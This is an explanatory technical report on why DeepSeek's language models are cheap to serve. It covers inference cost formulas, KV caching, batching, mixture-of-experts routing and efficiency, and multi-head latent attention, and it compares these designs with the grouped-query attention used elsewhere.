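# DeepSeek's inference efficiency: what makes it cheap to serve, and whether closed frontier models can use or already use the same designs

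## What it costs to answer a prompt, and what DeepSeek claims

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab that develops large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. It publishes its models' weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. It also sells access to the models over the internet, at prices far below those of most closed models. Closed models are those, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose developers publish neither the weights nor the design. DeepSeek attributes its low prices to its models' architecture and the software that serves them.

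Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, or serving. A developer pays to train a model roughly once but pays for inference on every request. A breakdown of inference costs is needed to judge DeepSeek's explanation of its prices and whether closed laboratories could use the same methods or already do.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model works on tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Inference has two phases. In prefill the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together, and in decode it writes the answer one token at a time.

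Each token passes through a stack of layers, 61 of them in DeepSeek-V3. Every layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with each earlier token's key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the earlier tokens' values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server can keep them in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

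To answer a 1,000-token prompt with 500 tokens, a model without a cache would have to process 1,000 tokens to write the first token of the answer, 1,001 to write the second, and so on, about 625,000 in all. With a cache, it processes 1,499.

Prefill speed depends mainly on how fast a chip can do arithmetic, while decode speed depends mainly on how fast it can read memory. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for this work, has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can multiply anything by them. During prefill, one fetch serves every token in the prompt, perhaps thousands, so the multiplications take longer than the fetching. During decode, the same fetch serves only one new token per request, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, explains that with a cache,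 the chip multiplies a matrix by a single vector instead of multiplying two matrices, which takes far less arithmetic for each byte it reads.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, works through an example in *InferenceX Articles* (2026). GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, needs about 21 GB of weights for each token it writes if each weight takes four bits. A server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs can read 64 terabytes a second from memory, so writing one token at a time for one user, it could produce at most about 3,000 tokens a second, however fast its chips do arithmetic. At eight bits per weight, the limit is half that. The fastest eight-bit run that SemiAnalysis measured reached 494 tokens a second, using software written specially for single users. The fastest with ordinary serving software reached 136. For every token, ordinary software starts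 and synchronises many small programs on the GPU, which adds delays on top of the wait for memory.

### Why servers make users share

Providers make tokens cheaper by batching, which means grouping requests from many users and computing their next tokens together, so that one fetch of the weights serves the whole group. Larger batches take longer per step, so each user receives tokens more slowly. In one configuration SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Because a provider can lower its cost per token by serving each user more slowly, a comparison of those costs means little unless it also gives the speed.

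Users in a batch share the weights, but each conversation has its own KV cache, and the server has to hold and read all of them. Zhao and colleagues put the cache of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, at 516 KB per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 52 GB. A server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB of memory, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the deployment notes from vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. At one byte per weight, Llama's weights take up 405 GB, which leaves room for at most 14 such conversations.

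Conversations of this length are common when models work as agents, using tools over many steps. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that every tool result is added to the text, and each later token requires attention over everything before it. A smaller cache per token lets the provider fit more users on the same chips, which is why so much of DeepSeek's design work goes into the cache.

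### From chip-hours to prices

Two formulas connect all this to money:

Serving cost per million tokens = hourly chip cost / (million tokens per chip-hour at full load × utilisation)

Price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

Utilisation is the share of available chip time spent on useful work. It falls below 100% because demand varies over the day while the provider pays for the chips around the clock. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.

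Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip costs $2 an hour, can produce 10 million tokens an hour at full load, and is busy half the time. It then produces an average of 5 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.40 per million. A provider that wants an 80% gross margin has to charge $0.40 / 0.2 = $2.00 per million.

By the same formula, the cost per token depends heavily on the choice of speed. At $2 per GPU-hour and full load, the SemiAnalysis configuration that produces 5,900 tokens a second per GPU generates about 21 million tokens an hour on each one, at 9 cents per million. A GPU producing 200 tokens a second generates 0.72 million tokens an hour, at $2.78 per million.

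The example treats all tokens alike, but in real services their cost depends on their type. Output tokens cost the most, because decode leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Input tokens cost less, and cached input costs even less because the provider already holds the KV cache from an earlier request, such as the previous turns of the same conversation, and only has to load it. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives off-peak prices for DeepSeek's newest model of RMB 0.02 per million tokens for cached input, RMB 1 for other input and RMB 4 for output.

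A buyer's bill therefore depends heavily on the mix of token types. SemiAnalysis is building a benchmark from recorded coding-agent sessions, in which the median input is 140,000 tokens long and at best about 99% of it could be read from the cache. A buyer pays RMB 0.14 for an input of that length if none of it is cached and about RMB 0.004 if 99.2% is. These are prices, not the provider's costs, and the margin may differ by token type.

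The formula gives the cost per token, but buyers care about the cost of a finished task. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records an October 2026 update that made V4.1-Flash write shorter answers. The price per token stayed the same, so a typical task cost less. Users can make a similar saving by lowering the model's reasoning effort, which can be set from 1 to 100. According to vLLM's notes, which cite DeepSeek's technical report, settings of 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy of full effort with well under half the tokens.

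### Five ways to be cheap

A low price can come from any term in the two formulas, or from the product itself.

1. The model may need less computation per token, or less reading from memory, which raises the number of tokens a chip can produce in an hour.
2. The provider may make better use of its chips. Better software gets more tokens out of the same model and chip, and steadier demand raises utilisation. Since August 2026 DeepSeek has charged half price outside peak hours, to encourage customers to move work into the quiet ones.
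3. The chips may be cheaper by the hour, because the provider found a good rental deal or cheap electricity, or because somebody subsidises them.
4. The provider may accept a thinner margin. In the example above, a provider content with 20% would charge $0.50 where the other charges $2.00, with no difference in engineering at all.
5. The model may be smaller or weaker, so that the buyer pays less and gets less. In its paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek itself placed its large V4 model roughly three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning benchmarks.

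DeepSeek explains its prices by the first two factors. The price alone cannot confirm this, because the factors multiply. Suppose a rival to the provider in the example gets 20 million tokens an hour from the same $2 chip and keeps it busy 60% of the time. Its cost is about $0.17 per million tokens, and at a 50% margin it charges $0.33, a sixth of the other provider's $2.00. Engineering and utilisation explain a factor of 2.4 and the lower margin explains 2.5, but a customer comparing the two price lists would see only the sixfold difference.

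### The models and the claims made for them

DeepSeek's recent models all use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Two numbers therefore describe a model's size: the total parameters, which the server must store, and the active parameters, which it uses to process each token. B stands for billion and T for trillion.

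| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 236B | 21B |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671B | 37B |
| R1 | January 2025 | 671B | 37B |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 671B | 37B |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6T | 49B |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 (preview) | 284B | 13B |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552B | 8B for input, 16B for output |

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has the same architecture as V3. V3.2 was developed from V3 through V3.1, and its only architectural change from V3.1 was a new form of attention, so its row repeats V3's figures. The total for V4.1-Flash excludes another 196B parameters, which according to vLLM's notes are in a lookup table that the model reads sparsely. V4.1-Flash's input figure is lower than its output figure because prefill runs only the first half of the layers.

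V4.1-Flash is the newest architecture. The larger V4.1-Pro had not appeared by 13 November 2026, the date of the latest entry in the change log. DeepSeek planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from mid-September but kept V4-Pro running after users objected.

DeepSeek's oldest efficiency claim is that a very large model can run with only as much computation as a much smaller one. The active share of its models' parameters has fallen from about 9% in V2 to 5.5% in V3 and 3% in V4-Pro. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 keeps about 70 KB per token in its KV cache, a seventh of what Llama 3.1 405B needs. They also report that V3 decodes faster through speculative decoding, in which a small extra module drafts tokens and the full model checks them in one pass.

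*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) claims that sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only some of the earlier ones, lets the model process long texts with much less computation and no substantial loss of quality. The V4 paper claims that at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needs, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. When it launched V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) said that the model's cache takes up a quarter as much of the GPU's fast memory as the previous generation's and an eighth as much disk space, and that the model "lets us serve more users at a lower cost."

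Some of these claims come closer than others to measuring cost in money. DeepSeek estimated the V4 percentages from the design, and they apply to texts of a million tokens, where attention accounts for most of the computation. On a short prompt, V4-Pro probably does more arithmetic than V3.2, because it activates 49B parameters compared with V3.2's 37B. Operation counts are also a better guide to the cost of prefill than of decode, where memory is the bottleneck.

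The V3.2 figures are more accurate. DeepSeek benchmarked its actual service on Nvidia's H800 GPUs and converted the results into dollars at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the same rent for its much-quoted figure of $5.576 million, which is the cost of training V3 and excludes the research before the final run. DeepSeek's boldest claim about serving is a theoretical profit of 545% over cost, which it published in early 2025 for one day of traffic to V3 and R1.

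## Mixture-of-experts: computing with a small part of the model

After the attention step, each layer of a language model runs a feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes each token separately. A dense model has one such network per layer and uses all of it for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model instead has dozens or hundreds of these networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

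Mixture-of-experts predates DeepSeek. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described layers with up to thousands of experts, of which the model evaluates only a handful for each input. Google researchers then applied the idea to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in designs such as GShard, which sends each token to two experts. Closed laboratories could read this work years before DeepSeek released its first model. DeepSeek contributed its own ways to divide up the experts and spread work evenly among them.

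### How a layer picks its experts

In V3, a token reaches the feed-forward stage as a list of 7,168 numbers, u. For each expert the router holds another list of the same length, which it learned in training. The layer then takes four steps, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* sets out as equations:

1. The router multiplies u by each expert's list, number by number, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The result is that expert's score.
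2. It keeps the 8 experts with the highest scores, out of 256.
3. It divides each of the 8 scores by their total, which gives 8 weights that add up to one.
4. The chosen experts process u. The layer multiplies each output by its weight, sums them and adds the result to u.

Suppose a layer had four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its router chose the top two. Those two would get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the others would not run. The next layer has its own experts and router, so the token is routed again there. V3 uses this routing in 58 of its 61 layers and keeps the first three dense.

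Routing takes very little computation. Scoring 256 experts takes about 1.8 million multiplications, while running one V3 expert uses all of its roughly 44 million parameters.

### Small experts and a shared one

Early MoE language models often had 8 or 16 large experts per layer. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) saw two problems with this design. With so few experts, each has to store unrelated kinds of knowledge in the same weights. Several experts also learn the same things, because every kind of text requires some common knowledge.

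To address the first problem, they split the experts into smaller ones and chose more of them for each token. A layer with 16 experts, two of which are chosen, has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and choosing eight of the resulting 64 gives about 4.4 billion combinations for the same amount of arithmetic. To address the second problem, they added a shared expert, which every token uses without it being selected by the router.

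DeepSeek tested this on models with 2B total and 0.3B active parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. It compared their loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. DeepSeek's design reached 1.808 and the GShard design 1.867. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to reach 1.808. The number of shared experts made little difference, with losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 for one, two and four of them.

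### Keeping the experts equally busy

A router trained without any constraint tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training, so the router picks them even more often, and the rest learn little. Uneven use also slows the model when the experts sit on different chips, because the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. The usual fix is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective. This penalty conflicts with the model's task of predicting text, and a strong one makes the model worse.

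In V3, DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable number called a bias. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it picks the top eight, but it still computes the weights from the original scores. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. A popular expert with a score of 0.80 and a bias of −0.05 therefore ranks below an expert with a score of 0.78 and a bias of 0.

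DeepSeek compared the two methods on MoE models of 15.7B and 228.7B parameters, and the bias method did better on most tests. At the larger size, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 40.2 to 46.3, while the score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. The gain seems to come from balancing the load over a whole training batch, which leaves experts free to specialise. The usual penalty balances the load within each text, so even a page of code has to use all the experts about equally. In another experiment in the same report, DeepSeek computed the penalty over the batch instead, and small models reached the same loss as with biases (2.253 for both at 1B parameters, against 2.258 for the per-text penalty).

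V4 keeps this scheme and V3's very weak per-text penalty. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model's first three layers are no longer dense but also use experts. In these layers, a fixed rule, not a learned router, chooses the experts based on the token's identity.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | Parameters per expert | Experts' share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
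| V3 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 44M | 98% |
| V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 | 25M | 98% |
| V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 66M | 97% |

The last two columns follow from the layer counts and widths in DeepSeek's reports.

### Why 5.5% active does not mean an 18-fold saving

V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token, although a token uses nine of the 257 experts in a layer, or 3.5%. The share of parameters is higher because every token also uses about 14B parameters outside the experts, most of them in the attention steps.

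The right baseline for V3's running cost is the smallest dense model that is as good as V3. V3's 671B total parameters are about 18 times its 37B active ones, but that ratio overstates the saving because it compares V3 with a dense 671B model, which ought to be much better given enough training. The smallest dense model that matches V3 has far fewer than 671B parameters, and the only way to find out how many is to train dense and MoE models on the same data and compare them.

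Dai and colleagues compared MoE and dense models twice at larger scale. In one comparison, they trained a 16.4B MoE model with 2.8B active parameters on the same 2 trillion tokens as DeepSeek's own dense 6.9B model. The two performed roughly equally well overall, and the MoE model needed 40.5% of the arithmetic, a saving of about 2.5 times. The ratio of total to active parameters would have suggested a saving of 5.9 times. The MoE model was better at recalling facts (64.8 against 59.7 on the trivia test TriviaQA) but worse at multiple-choice exams (45.0 against 48.2 on MMLU), which Dai and colleagues attributed to its much smaller attention layers. Those smaller layers also account for some of the saving in arithmetic.

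The second pair was a 145B MoE model and a dense 67B one. The MoE model needed 28.5% of the dense model's arithmetic and had a slightly lower loss, but it again scored lower on MMLU, 39.4 to 45.1. Both were trained on only 245 billion tokens, a small fraction of a normal training run.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, defines efficiency leverage as the computation a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the computation an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. The team trained more than 300 models of up to 28B parameters. They first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and amount of data for each type of model, so that poor settings would not skew the comparison. Leverage rose as the share of active experts fell, down to 0.8%, the lowest share tested. It also rose with the training budget.

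They then used the fitted formula to design a model with 17.5B parameters that activates 0.85B of them. According to the formula, its leverage should be more than seven. They trained it and a dense 6.1B model on the same trillion tokens, and the final losses were within 0.01 of each other. The MoE model averaged 45.5 on a broad set of tests, against 44.0 for the dense model, but scored much lower on one reasoning test, BBH (35.7 against 48.0).

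| MoE model (total / active) | Dense model of similar quality | Total ÷ active | Measured saving in arithmetic | Extra weights to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, 16.4B / 2.8B | 6.9B | 5.9 | 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Dai and colleagues, 144.6B / 22.2B | 67.4B | 6.5 | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Tian and colleagues, 17.5B / 0.85B | 6.1B | 21 | about 7 times | 2.9 times |

The model in the last row is the closest to V3, because it activates 4.9% of its parameters. If the same leverage held for V3, an equivalent dense model would have about 260B parameters, and MoE would cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 7. This is a rough guess, but it has better support than a factor of 18.

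Dai and colleagues also report one result in which performance depended almost entirely on total size. Their 2B MoE model almost matched a dense model with the same total number of parameters while using about a sixth of the arithmetic. However, they built that dense model by giving every layer 16 times the usual feed-forward weights, and a dense model of ordinary proportions would probably have reached the same loss with fewer parameters.

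DeepSeek's comparisons of V3 with other laboratories' models can't be used to measure the effect of MoE, because differences in training data and methods affect the results too much. V3, with an eleventh of the active parameters, beat the dense Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests in V3's technical report. But in the same table, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model less than a fifth the size of Llama 405B, also beat Llama on MMLU and on the mathematics test MATH.

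### How far the experiments carry

Experiments of this kind hold the data and the training recipe fixed, so a difference in the result comes from the design. They agree that MoE models do better than dense ones, and this evidence does not rely on DeepSeek's own claims. They also explain some results that favored dense models. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that tiny MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones on a normal amount of data but better on 20 times as much, 4 billion tokens. Tian and colleagues likewise saw their dense model learn faster at first and the MoE model catch up later. They suspect that this is why Clark and colleagues, who in 2022 trained models of all sizes on a fixed amount of data, found that the advantage of MoE fades with scale. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter, the same ratio as in the longer run of the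 tiny models.

Other studies help explain DeepSeek's move towards ever smaller active shares. Tencent's Hunyuan team ran 446 controlled experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and found that the best active share falls as the total number of parameters grows. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) trained models of 30M to 3B parameters and found that the total number of parameters accounted for 93% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% for the active number. So the experts a token skips still improve the model, because other tokens use them. Liew and colleagues also found that activating more experts is better when the total is fixed. This fits the Ling result, where the arithmetic per token was fixed and the total grew.

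Applying the seven-fold figure to V3 is an extrapolation from a much smaller model. V3's training run took roughly 600 times as much computation as the Ling team's 17.5B model, and V4-Pro has 90 times as many parameters as that model. The largest study of this kind cited in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) goes beyond 50B parameters. Leverage grew with the training budget throughout the Ling experiments, so there is no sign that it shrinks for larger models. Training a dense model that performs as well as V3 would settle the question, but by the Ling ratio it would take about seven times as much computation as training V3 did.

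Small experiments also miss problems that only appear at scale. DeepSeek reports sudden jumps in loss during the training of V4, always tied to extreme values in the MoE layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. The jumps came back even after DeepSeek returned to an earlier state of the model. DeepSeek found two fixes, though it says it does not fully understand why either works. One caps the extreme values inside the experts. The other picks the experts with a slightly older copy of the model, which slows training by about 20% while in use. A lab that adopts MoE for a very large model has to be ready for such problems.

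All these savings are also counts of arithmetic operations. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that such counts leave out hardware and software, and they leave memory and communication to future work. Arithmetic, weights read and weights stored rise and fall together in a dense model, but they don't have to in an MoE model. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026), three MoE designs with almost the same arithmetic per token had between 5.3B and 10B total parameters.

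### What the design costs to serve

The first drawback is memory use, because the server has to hold every expert in case the next token needs it. At one byte each, V3's weights alone take up 671 GB, more than half the memory of a server with eight H200 GPUs. In the equal-quality pairs above, the MoE models had two to three times as many weights as the dense models. This drawback may not apply to models trained under a tight memory limit. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 280 experiments with models of up to 5B total parameters and finds that MoE can make better use of a fixed amount of memory than a dense design. One likely reason is that MoE needs less arithmetic per token, so the same training budget covers more text.

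Mixture-of-experts also adds traffic between chips. When the experts sit on different chips, the token's list of numbers has to travel to each chosen expert and the result has to come back. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek counts one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, or 21.5 KB per expert. With 6 experts in each of 61 layers, that comes to as much as 8 MB per token.

Whether this traffic slows the system down depends on how much computation each expert does per byte moved. If h is the length of the token's list and d is the width of the expert, one visit takes 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, which is 2d operations per byte. For V4-Pro, with d = 3,072, that is 6,144 operations per byte. If a chip does no more than that in the time its network connection moves one byte, the software can overlap the data transfer with the computation so that it adds no delay. Smaller experts lower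 this limit, since halving d halves the operations per byte.

This probably explains why DeepSeek has not made its experts as small as its own argument suggests. Tian and colleagues measure fineness as twice the length of the token's list divided by the width of an expert, and they got the lowest loss at values of 8 to 12. Liew and colleagues' best range, on the same measure, is 8 to 16. V3 is at 7 and V4-Pro at 4.7, so both models have coarser experts than those that did best in these experiments. The drop in quality may be slight. Wan and colleagues trained more than 670 MoE models and found that the range of nearly optimal designs widens with scale, so builders of large models have room to choose a design that suits the hardware.

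The third drawback affects providers with little traffic. In a dense model, the chip reads the weights once to serve every user in the batch. In an MoE model, the users' tokens go to different experts. In one V3 layer, for example, each token goes to 8 of the 256 routed experts. If 32 conversations in a batch each generated one token and the experts were chosen at random, about 163 experts would get at least one token, and the chip would have to read all 163 from memory. That is about 5 experts per token instead of 8, so batching 32 users cuts the weights read per token by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 32 in a dense model.

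The saving returns when batches are large. With 8,192 tokens in the batch, each expert serves 256 of them on average, and the memory read per token falls to 1/32 of one expert's weights. DeepSeek gets batches this large by spreading the experts over many chips. Even so, according to its V3 report, each expert usually handles no more than 256 tokens at a time during decoding, and memory access is still the bottleneck. A company that runs the published weights for a few dozen users at a time has to store the whole model and gets little of the saving.

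## Latent attention: storing less for each token

Mixture-of-experts cuts the arithmetic for each token but leaves the KV cache as large as before. DeepSeek shrank the cache with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it introduced in V2 and kept in V3.

### Why standard attention needs so much memory

An attention layer runs many small attention computations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own weight matrices for making queries, keys and values, so different heads can pick up different relationships in the text. V3 has 128 heads per layer, and each query, key and value is a list of 128 numbers. A head scores each earlier token by the dot product of its query and that token's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It then sums the values as usual. The layer joins the results of all 128 heads and multiplies them by an output matrix to get a single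 list of 7,168 numbers again.

In standard attention, the server caches a key and a value for every head:

Cache per token = layers × 2 × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Each number in the cache usually takes two bytes, so a model with V3's dimensions would need 61 × 2 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, about 4 MB, for every token of every conversation.

Most developers avoid this with grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several heads share one key and one value but keep separate queries. The formula stays the same, except that the number of groups replaces the number of heads. With a single group, known as multi-query attention, the cache is tiny, but Zadouri, Strauss and Dao note in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) that so much sharing makes the model worse.

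The size of the cache limits how many users a server can handle. A server with eight H200 GPUs has 457 GB left after loading V3's weights at one byte each. If it used all of that for the cache, it could hold this many conversations of 100,000 tokens:

| Attention in a model of V3's dimensions | Numbers cached per layer | Cache per token | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 128 heads | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 1 |
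| GQA, 8 groups | 2,048 | 250 KB | 18 |
| Multi-query, 1 group | 256 | 31 KB | 146 |
| MLA | 576 | 70 KB | 65 |

In *NVFP4-MLA*, Ni, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) measured what happens when the cache no longer fits in memory. They replayed recorded coding-agent sessions on R1 with 43 GiB of cache space per prefill GPU. With 48 sessions open and the cache stored in 8 bits per number, the server found only 77% of the input tokens in the cache and had to recompute the rest. One request in ten waited at least 108 seconds for its first token. A 4-bit format fitted 60% more tokens into the same space, which raised the share found in the cache to 87% and cut that wait to 31 seconds.

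### One short list in place of 256

With standard attention, a layer of V3's size would compute 128 keys and 128 values for each token. Together these contain 32,768 numbers, all computed from a list of only 7,168, so much of what the cache holds is redundant. Zadouri and colleagues cite research showing that a few directions capture almost all the variation in the keys.

MLA stores a compressed version instead. For each token, a V3 layer takes these steps, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

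1. It multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers by a matrix, which gives a list of 512 numbers called the latent vector. The server caches this list.
2. It multiplies the latent vector by another matrix to get 128 keys, one per head, and by a third matrix to get 128 values.
3. Each head uses its keys and values as in standard attention.

The model learns all three matrices in training, so the latent vector comes to hold what the heads need.

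Taken literally, step 2 would be very expensive in decode. To write one token, the server would have to rebuild the keys and values of every earlier token in the conversation. It can avoid this by changing the order of the multiplications. Let c be a token's latent vector, W one head's key matrix and q the head's query. The head's score for that token is

q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose c is (2, 1), q is (1, 2, 1) and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The rebuilt key Wc is (2, 1, 3), and its dot product with q is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Converting the query instead gives Wᵀq = (2, 3), and its dot product with c is 4 + 3 = 7. The server converts each head's query once per new token, however long the conversation is, and compares it directly with the cached latent vectors.

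The same reordering works for the values. Summing the latent vectors and then multiplying the total by the value matrix gives the same result as rebuilding every value and then summing. Engineers call this reordering absorption because the key and value matrices become part of the query and output computations.

A server can also merge the query and key matrices in advance. This saves arithmetic but requires reading more data from memory, as Geens and Verhelst (2025) point out in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*. In V3, the merged matrix is three times the size of the two it replaces. In their simulations, recomputing the merged matrix at every step was faster, except on chips with slow arithmetic relative to their memory speed.

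### Why position needs a separate key

Absorption works only if the same matrix W applies to every token. Most language models encode word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. With rotated keys, every token would in effect have its own matrix, so no single converted query would work for all of them.

DeepSeek leaves the latent vector unrotated and gives each token an extra 64-number key that is rotated and shared by all heads in the layer. Each head makes a matching 64-number query and adds the two dot products to get its score. The server therefore caches 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer for each token.

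Some designs are harder to combine with MLA for the same reason. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, stabilises training by dividing each key by its own size. *MLAfication* (Wang, Xie and Ji, 2026) explains that this size differs from token to token, so a fixed matrix cannot do the division. A developer who wants both MLA and this division has to either approximate it, or store extra numbers and write special code to use them.

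### Where V3's sevenfold advantage comes from

V3's cache takes 61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token. Zhao and colleagues compared this with two dense models that use GQA with eight groups:

| Model | Layers | Numbers cached per layer | Cache per token | Relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) | 61 | 576 | 70 KB | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (GQA) | 80 | 2,048 | 328 KB | 4.7 |
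| Llama 3.1 405B (GQA) | 126 | 2,048 | 516 KB | 7.3 |

MLA accounts for only about half of the sevenfold gap to Llama. GQA with eight groups stores 3.6 times as many numbers per layer as MLA, and the other factor of two comes from Llama having twice as many layers. A version of V3 with GQA would also have 61 layers, so 3.6 is the fair measure of MLA's saving. V4 and V4.1 later cut the cache further by other means.

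### Whether the compression makes the model worse

DeepSeek tested MLA's quality in its 2024 V2 paper. According to a summary by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, GQA did worse than standard attention and MLA did slightly better.

MLA has a theoretical advantage over GQA because each head has its own keys and values, while GQA heads in the same group share them. *TransMLA* (2025) includes a proof that MLA can represent some patterns of attention that GQA cannot. But this flexibility seems to matter little in practice. In *GQLA* (2026), Meng and Pan trained variants of MLA in which groups of eight heads share their key and value matrices. With the same training data, the variants' loss was 0.018 higher than MLA's in the smallest model and 0.004 higher in the largest.

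The most useful test from outside DeepSeek comes from Z.ai, which compared GQA and MLA while designing its own large model. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that plain MLA was worse than GQA with eight groups on all four tests. Z.ai traced the gap to its optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, which treated the matrices of all the heads as one block. Adjusting each head's part separately closed most of the gap.

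| Version | Numbers cached per layer | RACE (reading) | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, 8 groups | 2,048 | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| MLA | 576 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA, heads adjusted separately | 576 | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| Same, with a third fewer heads | 576 | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

Z.ai concluded that the corrected MLA matches GQA, but GQA still leads by 1.5 to 2.6 points on three of Z.ai's four tests. DeepSeek trained V3 with a different optimiser, AdamW, so V3 may never have had this problem.

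Two smaller comparisons also found little difference in quality. Zadouri and colleagues trained models of 1.47B parameters and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 10.20 with GQA and 10.25 with MLA. In *Multi-head Temporal Latent Attention* (2025), MLA and GQA used about the same amount of memory in a speech-translation test. MLA's translations scored slightly higher (22.97 against 22.75), and MLA took 97 seconds, compared with 191 for GQA.

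These outside results are weaker than DeepSeek's own because they don't show that MLA consistently improves quality. But they do support the claim that matters for cost, that a developer can replace eight-group GQA with MLA's much smaller cache and lose little or no quality if the training recipe suits MLA.

### The price in arithmetic

The converted queries are longer than ordinary ones. For each cached token, a GQA head does 128 multiplications to get the score and 128 more to add the value to its sum, while an MLA head does 576 and then 512. Ni and colleagues calculate that MLA does 4.25 times as much arithmetic as GQA with eight groups but reads 3.6 times fewer cached numbers.

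During decode, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, so extra arithmetic adds almost no time until the chip runs out of spare capacity. Nvidia's H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3, can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. By Meng and Pan's count, GQA with eight groups needs 16 operations per byte and MLA needs 242, so MLA uses most of the arithmetic capacity that GQA would leave idle. Nvidia's H20 has faster memory but less than a sixth of the H800's arithmetic power, so it can do only 31 operations per byte.

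The effect on speed follows from the chips' peak figures. This is the time a model of V3's dimensions needs for attention to write one token after 100,000 cached ones:

| Chip | Attention | Reading the cache | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | GQA, 8 groups | 7.5 ms | 0.4 ms |
| H800 | MLA | 2.1 ms | 1.7 ms |
| H20 | GQA, 8 groups | 5.2 ms | 2.7 ms |
| H20 | MLA | 1.5 ms | 11.5 ms |

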